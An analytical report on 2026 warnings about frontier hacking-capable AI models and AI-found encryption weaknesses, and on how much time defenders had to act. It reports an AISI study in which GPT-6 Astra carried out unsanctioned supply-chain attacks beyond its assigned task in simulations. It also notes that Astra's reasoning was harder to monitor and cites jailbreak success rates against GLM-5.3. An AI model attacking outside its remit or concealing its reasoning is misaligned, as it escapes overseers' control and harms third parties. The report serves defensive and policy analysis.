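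Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Outside firms then checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 62% at that level. By September, among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, although they may also prefer to think well of their own work. Probably only a little over half of the flaws that the model rated high or critical were that serious.

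The best independent evidence about attacks comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

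The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model later passed both tests, taking over the company network in six of ten attempts and completing the industrial simulation in three of ten. Anyone who dismissed the warning because of the April failures would have been wrong within months. On the whole, Anthropic was right about the capability but somewhat exaggerated the number of serious flaws. Most defenders should have done the same things in either case, because weakly defended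 organizations are very common.

### How long the head start lasted

At the launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months. On April 30, 23 days later, the AI Security Institute published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios, GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in two of ten attempts, while the version of Mythos Preview tested in April completed it in three. The institute later put GPT-5.5's score at three as well. Willison (2026) noted that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

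OpenAI's model didn't immediately end the defenders' head start. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version and kept the less restricted one for vetted defenders, so an attacker would have needed a way around the safeguards. But Anthropic no longer controlled when the head start would end, because a mistake by OpenAI could now have given attackers a comparable model.

It also weakened the case for keeping Mythos Preview from so many defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that attackers could already download and run nearly as capable models without being observed, while the rules denied defenders the best one. The argument is persuasive for giving access to hospitals and small software companies that could have passed a security check, but weaker for releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, since attackers would have gained the better model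 too.

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Saxe described, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that vetted security partners took part in the testing. The company then released the weights. A maintainer needs about two weeks just to patch one serious flaw, and users need more time to install the fix.

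In late September, Anthropic acknowledged that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the US government's testing center had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable for hacking among open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.3's safeguards matter less than a private model's because, as the AI Security Institute points out, users can remove them from a downloaded copy.

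The head start *h* therefore lasted nearly six months, from March to about the end of August. Partners with early access had most of that time. The public had less than five months from the announcement, and the organizations that joined in June had less than three. All of these periods are shorter than six months, the low end of Anthropic's estimate. A company that had planned for a year of repairs, the middle of that range, would have been about 40% of the way through when attackers could download GLM-5.3.

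Mozilla and Cloudflare could have fixed many flaws in even three months, but open-source projects were in a much worse position. At about the time GLM-5.3 became available, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. In May, the company had expected its findings to include nearly 3,900 serious ones. Even if all 421 were serious, about nine in ten of the expected serious flaws would still have been unpatched.

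## GPT-6 Astra: general warnings shortly before a release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. Before the release, more than 100 companies called for stronger cyber defense, and financial regulators published their own warnings. Anyone following the news knew that better hacking tools were coming, but a bank or water company couldn't learn from these warnings which of its systems were at risk.

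| 2026 | Days before release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 27 | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| August 10 | 24 | OpenAI offers vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model |
| August 27 | 7 | More than 100 companies publish an open letter on cyber defense |
| September 1 | 2 | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating |
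| September 2 | 1 | The UK's Financial Conduct Authority publishes a review of AI and cyber resilience |
| September 3 | 0 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |

### How dangerous OpenAI thought the model was

OpenAI rates its models under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

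OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had been testing Astra for a few days and had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The delay *d* in the timing condition was therefore a few days at most, compared with about 15 months for the advice on voice login. OpenAI also warned before it was certain, which helps defenders who need a long time to prepare.

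However, the announcement listed only steps that OpenAI would take itself, such as testing Astra in isolated environments and pausing work that didn't meet its new security rules. It gave outsiders no advice and no release date.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, contains some of the strongest evidence. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no hints. The browser attack worked after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

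Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that attackers could do meaningful harm with the model, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results are hard to reconcile with a definition that requires success against "many hardened" systems. Irregular may have used a stricter meaning of "hardened", or given the model less time. OpenAI's rating was still sensible, because it led the company to strengthen its safeguards, and underrating the model would have been much more dangerous than overrating it.

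### What the open letter asked for

The letter of August 27, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, opens with "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated "in the coming months", and named hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure among the likely targets. The signatories included banks, insurers and security vendors as well as technology companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

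The signatories asked every organization to treat the problem like a serious security incident and put it ahead of everything except critical business operations. Companies should fix their most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work. If a company can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system another way, such as by limiting which machines can connect to it.

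They wanted security vendors to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and to measure progress by how many organizations are protected and how quickly attacks are contained. They wanted governments to pay for defenses at essential services that lack money or staff, and to speed up programs that give trusted defenders access to AI models. The letter's requests to AI developers included model access, significant funding, training, private disclosure of flaws, and "credible threat assessments" for governments and security partners.

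This is sound advice, and the division of work is sensible, since a small water company can't do much about the software it buys. But the letter gives no deadlines or sums of money. It also doesn't mention Astra, which OpenAI released a week after publishing the letter. A hospital manager who read only the letter would have known that the threat was growing, but not that a particular model was about to come out.

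### The regulators' warnings

Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* recounts warnings from financial authorities in the same period. In late August, Australian regulators warned that AI could take minutes to find and exploit flaws that might have taken experts months to find. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, then wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Bailey asked financial institutions to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once, and stressed the importance of being able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines.

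The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, followed with *Frontier AI cyber resilience* on September 2. The publication summarizes what firms had told the FCA about using AI models and preparing for attacks, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, called it an "alert". It introduces no new rules and doesn't mention Astra. The FCA had described these models as a "step-change in capability" in May and had talked to firms since, so the publication date may have been unrelated to OpenAI's plans.

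The review is still useful, especially for the smaller firms it was meant to help. Firms told the FCA that AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond. Even after experts dismissed many of the findings, enough real flaws remained to strain the teams that repair them. AI models could also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so some firms had stopped judging each flaw by its severity score alone and instead looked at what an attacker could disrupt by using it.

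The FCA suggested that firms ask where repairs will get stuck, whether they can install urgent fixes without breaking something else, and whether their main suppliers have prepared for many more patches. A bank could start answering these questions in a day, but it could hardly act on the answers before the release.

### Who got the model or its findings early

The makers of some affected software got the most specific warnings. After the tests on the browser and operating system, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers. OpenAI was also reporting two other previously unknown flaws that Astra had discovered during a test. Irregular was privately disclosing its own findings, including a flaw that let outsiders read and change data in a widely used cloud database. Some of this work was still under way on September 3, and OpenAI withheld product names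 because some systems might remain unpatched.

At least one government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had Astra before the public did. In simulations with some safeguards off, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported the opposite trend in its own tests, where Astra stayed within its permitted limits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published its result on September 28, more than three weeks after the release, so companies deciding whether to use Astra in the meantime had mainly OpenAI's account.

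OpenAI's two announcements before the release named no bank or infrastructure operator that had received the model or findings about its own systems, though the company may have contacted some privately. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios included a break-in at international financial systems causing multibillion-dollar losses, and the disruption of industrial control systems, so the people who run those systems would have been obvious candidates for early testing.

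On September 3, OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its restricted access program for defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". The first Daybreak members therefore had a head start of only days, much shorter than that of the first Project Glasswing partners.

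OpenAI didn't give all these users the same abilities, though. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Other defenders would get more of these abilities later, through an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI found that the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a working attack that proves a flaw is real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders use such proofs to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals could use the same code to break in.

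### How well the safeguards were likely to hold

Because of these restrictions, attackers didn't automatically gain Astra's hacking abilities on September 3. They would have had to get past the safeguards, steal the model, or get into a trusted user's account.

OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added separate programs that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous answers. Tested without those programs, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies then tested the complete system and found no trick serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new tricks, which the company tried to block before the release.

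These results are encouraging, but OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some weaknesses that can be exploited across many kinds of request. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal what it was doing. Defenders therefore had reason to expect some delay between the release and serious misuse, but could not know how long it would last.

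### The test in December

On December 1, AISI published stronger evidence of what Astra can do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in, so a model had to find an unintended one.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

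The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. So the test doesn't show whether a customer using the public version could break into a real company, or how often a company's security staff would notice and stop the attack.

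Later test results support OpenAI's decision to warn people in August. Eight months after Mythos Preview first took over a weakly defended test network, two models could reliably defeat one that experts had tried to make secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice would have been just as useful before September, but the evidence for it came almost three months after the release.

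### What a defender could do with the warning

A company that took the August 7 announcement seriously had 27 days, enough to install overdue updates, require a second proof of identity for remote logins, remove unneeded permissions, and practice restoring its systems from backups. None of this depends on knowing which flaws Astra can find. A company that waited for the open letter had a week, enough to find its most exposed systems and put more people on them, and one that waited for the FCA's review had a day.

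Defenders could also ask for better tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, on August 10. This help was practical and timely, but judging by Irregular's tests of the standard models, defenders using GPT-5.6-Cyber would probably have missed many flaws that Astra could find.

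A general warning is much less useful to a maintainer who has to repair a particular program. Maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, well within 27 days, but they can't start until someone tells them what is wrong. The warning also does little for an operator with old equipment. The letter's signatories asked organizations to upgrade or replace insecure systems, which can take a year or more at a water plant that has to keep running.

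If attackers get an equivalent of Astra as quickly as they got an equivalent of Mythos Preview, which took less than five months from that model's announcement, they will have it around the end of 2026. An operator that began a 12-month replacement on the day of the warning would then finish about seven months too late. This is a rough guess, and someone could defeat Astra's safeguards sooner.

### Wide defensive use or a longer restricted period?

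OpenAI argues that it should make models like Astra widely available so that defenders have them before attackers do. Other developers are improving quickly too, so if OpenAI holds a model back for a year, defenders may spend that year without it and then face attackers who have something similar. Limiting access to a small group of early users also leaves out most of the hospitals and utilities that need help. OpenAI could reasonably add that it had withheld the most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers, who mostly wanted Astra for other work.

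The argument for waiting longer is that defenders already knew of more flaws than they could fix. Firms told the FCA that the value they got from AI depended less on which model they used than on the tools, controls and people around it. A few more months to clear a backlog might have helped them more than a better way of finding flaws. Astra's general release also made any mistake in the safeguards more serious, because many more people could look for a way around them.

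OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it used the time to strengthen its own safeguards. Its announcements don't suggest that it asked banks or utilities how long they needed. The strongest case is for a modest further delay, until the makers of the browser, the operating system and the other products that Astra had broken into could release patches and customers could install them. One or two months would probably have covered most of that work. On August 7, OpenAI could have announced a minimum waiting period so that everyone else knew how much time they had. A year's delay would have been harder to justify, since rivals would probably have caught up long before it ended.

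## The encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In November and December 2026, AI developers reported weaknesses in encryption, usually the slowest defense to replace. Anthropic published one set of results in full on November 30. These results concern the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards but don't make those standards breakable in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. Both companies told the US government about these weaknesses and kept the details secret.

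A government warning and Anthropic's results became news in the same week, and even the specialist press mixed them up. On December 2, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to the results, which Anthropic had just published. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the two were unrelated.

### The lattice papers

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. Digital signatures, a related method, let a phone check that an update came from its maker. A large quantum computer could break older versions of both, so NIST ran an open competition for replacements and published the first standards in 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices.

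A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a spot slightly off the grid is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds, unless one has secret information about the grid. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but gives attackers something to exploit. Unstructured lattices are slower and may be safer.

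Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Two weeks later it published four papers, one on the attack and three that strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Outside experts from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, published their own assessment on the same day. People who heard about the attack could therefore immediately check what experts outside Anthropic thought of it.

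### Why the attack does not threaten today's standards

Cryptographers judge an attack partly by how fast its cost grows as the encryption gets larger. Let *n* be the size of each structured block in a lattice. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), if the number of blocks stays the same, the cost of the new attack grows roughly as

n^(A × log₂ n), which equals 2^(A × (log₂ n)²)

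where *A* is a constant. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ *n*)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about 27%. In an attack whose cost grows exponentially with *n*, the exponent would double. Someone who enlarged the blocks to make the encryption safer would therefore gain much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had expected.

That is an important mathematical result, but the attack needs far too much computation to be practical at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. In the formula above, with *n* at 256, this means that *A* is larger than 1,000 ÷ 64, or about 15.6. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin wrote that the attacker would need a quantum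 computer noticeably larger than the universe. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far from practical.

The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards also keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, which works against the attack by making its exponent larger.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices. The papers are therefore closer to a forecast than to a warning that a defense has failed.

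The main danger was that organizations would postpone their move to post-quantum cryptography. CIRG advised against this, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort than the new attack requires. It recommended choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining methods that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a method. It also urged NIST to standardize more alternatives. NIST had already chosen one backup, HQC, which doesn't use lattices.

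Anthropic handled this disclosure well. It named the affected methods, published the mathematics, and gave reviewers time to estimate the resources an attack would require. Full publication was also fairly safe, because nobody can carry out the attack. Even so, rumors spread during the two weeks of secrecy. The Guardian reported on November 28 that AI companies were holding back major findings about encryption, and speculation continued all weekend. It is unclear whether the rumors were about the lattice papers or the other discoveries, which were still secret.

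### The warning about encryption in use

Officials first acknowledged those other discoveries on December 2. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's secret communications and breaks those of other countries. It told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had privately told the government about findings that affect some of today's encryption, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

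On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. They had consulted the companies and concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Taken literally, this does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. The agencies also wanted companies to upgrade quickly because AI was improving fast.

Eight technology companies backed the government's advice that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Together they run much of the internet's infrastructure, so their support meant that many customers would get better encryption without doing anything.

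The Bank of England also told British banks on Wednesday to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible, at the first meeting of its new Systemic Resilience Council, according to a Reuters report retold in Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). Reuters relied on two people who had heard about the discussion. The Bank set no new deadline.

The Bank of England had begun pressing firms earlier. On November 30, Clancy's *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (2026) reported that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable. The next day, Katharine Braddick, the head of Britain's bank regulator, told Parliament that regulators were concerned about recent developments in cryptography. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) linked her remarks to the lattice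 papers. The regulators may also have known about the secret findings, but no public source confirms this.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up part of the confusion on Thursday, December 3, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that a new and valid discovery had been made about algorithms now in use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse did say that there was no immediate threat, criminals were unlikely to be able to use the discovery, and the public shouldn't worry about bank accounts.

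NIST (2026) posted a short statement late that afternoon, saying it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up their migration aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves wrote on Saturday, December 5, that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months". The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their best models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

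### What the public does not know

The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this because they are deliberately withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. The delay *d* in the timing condition may have been days or weeks for the government. It was longer for everyone else, and "recent months" could mean two months or six.

Withholding the dates may be justified, because a rival could use them to estimate how capable a model has to be to find such a weakness, or how long the search takes. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the companies and the government acted quickly. They could solve this by giving a dated record to an independent auditor now and promising to publish it once most organizations have migrated. Anthropic already does something similar with the hashes it publishes for software flaws.

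Officials also have not said which methods are affected, how much easier an attack has become, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses. It especially matters whether an attack needs a quantum computer. If it does, the head start *h* lasts at least until someone builds one. Otherwise, *h* could end as soon as another researcher makes the same discovery.

Someone else may soon discover one of the secret weaknesses. Two companies each found weaknesses within months, and they warned in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Attackers could download a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview less than six months after Anthropic began testing it. If another developer needed six months from December 2 to find one of the secret weaknesses, the head start would end in early June 2027. This estimate is rough because new mathematics may be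 harder to reproduce than general hacking skill, and because the head start began before December.

### How the deadlines compare

The companies' plans for their own systems are the best public evidence of how seriously they take the problem. They had expected to finish migrating in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

| Who | What must change | Deadline |
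|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of US national security systems | New products | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| British organizations | A list of what they use and a plan | 2028 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | 2030 |
| British organizations | The highest-priority systems | Before January 2031 |
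| US federal agencies | Digital signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| British organizations | Everything else | 2035 |

(Reports differ on when US agencies must finish completely. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, gave 2035, while Otto wrote that an executive order in June had moved the deadline to 2030.)

The two companies that know most about the weaknesses therefore plan to finish about three and a half years before British organizations have to upgrade even their most important systems. This doesn't prove that the British deadline is too late, because AI developers are attractive targets for foreign spies, they have plenty of engineers, and much of their equipment is new. But a bank deciding whether it can safely wait until 2030 should give more weight to the companies' own plans than to the reassurances in their statement.

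Britain did not change its timetable after the discovery. Whitehouse said only that the discovery should end any suggestion that the dates were optional. NIST, by contrast, plans to publish a faster schedule for retiring older methods, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

### Should the warning have named the methods?

On December 4, Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, made the most detailed case against the secrecy. Soghoian objected that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, had named no algorithms and had not even linked to its statement from its home page. The academic experts who could have explained the problem were mostly silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. The public had only hints from company executives, former officials and bloggers, some of whom contradicted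 each other.

Soghoian feared this would lead to a rushed upgrade, like the work to fix computers before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. Rushing raises costs and can take important systems offline during the upgrade.

The government's warnings caused confusion. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond what the NSA had announced. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

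The R Street Institute, a think tank, also worried about haste, but it didn't ask for the algorithms' names. In its *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton objected to the word "immediate" because most of the work the NSA wanted would take months or years. Dalton argued that organizations should begin immediately, but that trying to finish immediately would cause failures. Dalton added that the necessary steps are the same no matter how urgent the discovery makes them.

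The main argument for saying little is that defenders can act without knowing which problem is affected. Every organization that uses the older public-key methods already had to replace them because of quantum computers, and the replacements exist. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, advised ordinary users simply to keep their software up to date. Naming the problem would help attackers by showing them which one is worth months of work.

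The names would still have some value to defenders, because few organizations can replace everything at once. Suppose six months of the head start remain, and a bank needs 48 months to replace all its encryption but only 12 to replace the affected systems. If the bank didn't know which systems were affected, it might leave one of them until last and be exposed for 42 months. Publishing the name would reduce that to at most 12 months, even if it ended the head start immediately.

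A cloud provider that will finish in seven months either way is in the opposite position, because it would be exposed for one month if the name stayed secret and for up to seven if it were disclosed.

The example supports keeping the names secret at first, because a few large providers protect most internet traffic and can migrate quickly. It also supports publishing them later, because slow organizations need to know what to replace first. The names would help less if nearly all of a bank's systems used the affected methods. The government and the two companies could have announced on December 2 that they would name the methods on a fixed date, for example in July 2027, by which time the companies expect to have finished their own migrations.

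Keeping the weakness secret also didn't require withholding what was still safe. Officials told people to move quickly to the post-quantum standards two days after Anthropic had raised doubts about the mathematics behind two of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier was surprised by the advice because all the post-quantum methods are relatively new. The NSA still recommended the standards, but Soghoian pointed out that NIST seemed to have expressed confidence only with respect to the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say until December 5 that the secret findings didn't affect the standards either. Saying so on December 2 would have been just as safe and much more useful.

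### Could operators act on what they were told?

The NSA gave operators of national security systems a six-step plan along with its warning. First, they should list everywhere they use public-key encryption. Second, they should change the settings of TLS, the system that protects connections to websites, so that it no longer accepts weaker options. Third, they should set up new certificate authorities, the services that confirm a computer's identity. Fourth, they should issue new certificates and sign their software again. Fifth, they should update firmware, the software built into devices. Sixth, they should identify equipment they can't fix and monitor it closely.

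Operators can change some TLS settings immediately, but the other changes take longer, and some have to happen in order. For example, an agency can't issue new certificates until it has a new certificate authority. It may also struggle to buy suitable products, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal security certification in September, according to the R Street Institute.

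For equipment that can't be upgraded yet, Matishak and Martin reported, the guidance suggests using larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as 3,072-bit keys for RSA, a public-key method from the 1970s. This advice is valuable because the operators of old equipment have the greatest need to know which older methods they can still use.

The guidance also lists several methods for operators to find and remove, some of them common outside government. It includes no claim that any of them is broken, and none was approved for national security systems in the first place. Outsiders searched the list for clues to the discovery. Because the published information is partial, defenders can't tell whether the list is routine, and attackers can search it for clues too.

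The NSA's priorities may not suit most organizations, which don't run national security systems. Bellovin pointed out on SMBlog that the agency has to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care about someone's old shopping records by then. In the inequality for encrypted data, the NSA's *s* is 75 years, so it is already too late to protect some of its messages. Most shops have an *s* close to zero for most of their data, so they have time to migrate in an orderly way. Hospitals and law firms may not realize how close they are to the NSA's position.

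Ordinary internet users had the least to do. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement. A browser maker and a few cloud companies can upgrade millions of connections this way.

A bank's task is harder because it has to coordinate changes to its internal systems with its suppliers and the other banks it exchanges messages with. A delay at one supplier may hold up several banks. The banks could begin listing their systems on December 2 and ask suppliers for dates. They couldn't learn from the warning whether the British timetable was still fast enough or, beyond NIST's general advice to start with critical systems, which systems to replace first.

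The warning therefore gave operators enough information to start the work but not to plan it. NIST's new schedule could provide much of the missing information by setting a separate retirement date for each older method. Operators would then know what to replace first, and NIST would not have to explain the order of the dates. Attackers could still learn something from unusual dates, but much less than from a description of the weakness.

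### The government as the first recipient

Telling the government first had advantages. The government owns some of the systems most worth attacking, and it can share secrets with allies and bring cloud providers, chip makers and utilities together. By contrast, nobody warned CERT/CC about Spectre and Meltdown before it had to advise the public on them.

But the NSA also breaks codes, and a secret weakness in widely used encryption would help it spy. Soghoian asked whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. Soghoian argued that if the NSA had known and kept quiet, other organizations lost years in which they could have migrated calmly.

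A similar suspicion arose in April 2014, after researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it, but the NSA denied this.

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal such flaws. The White House published its charter in November 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. Other agencies with an interest can object. A board then tries to reach agreement. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.

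The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage attackers could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the vendor. If it decides to withhold it, the board has to reconsider every year. The NSA runs the office that manages the process.

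Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter was written mainly for flaws in products, where there is a vendor to notify and a patch to write. It also allows exceptions when an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts what the government can share. It is unclear whether the agencies put the findings from Anthropic and OpenAI through the process.

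The NSA's public warning is some evidence that it put defense first this time. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would probably not have urged people to abandon the older methods. Still, a vague warning could serve both defense and exploitation, because the United States could protect its own networks quickly while slower countries stayed exposed. There is no evidence that the agencies intended this, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

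Foreign organizations depend on American decisions. Britain's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, heard about the discovery because it has a close intelligence partnership with the NSA. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA. A bank in a country without such a partnership could rely only on the public statements.

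Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and their joint statement came three days after the government's. Such coordination is reasonable for a dangerous secret, but disclosure usually has a deadline because the recipient of a report may prefer to wait. No deadline for either side has been made public in this case.

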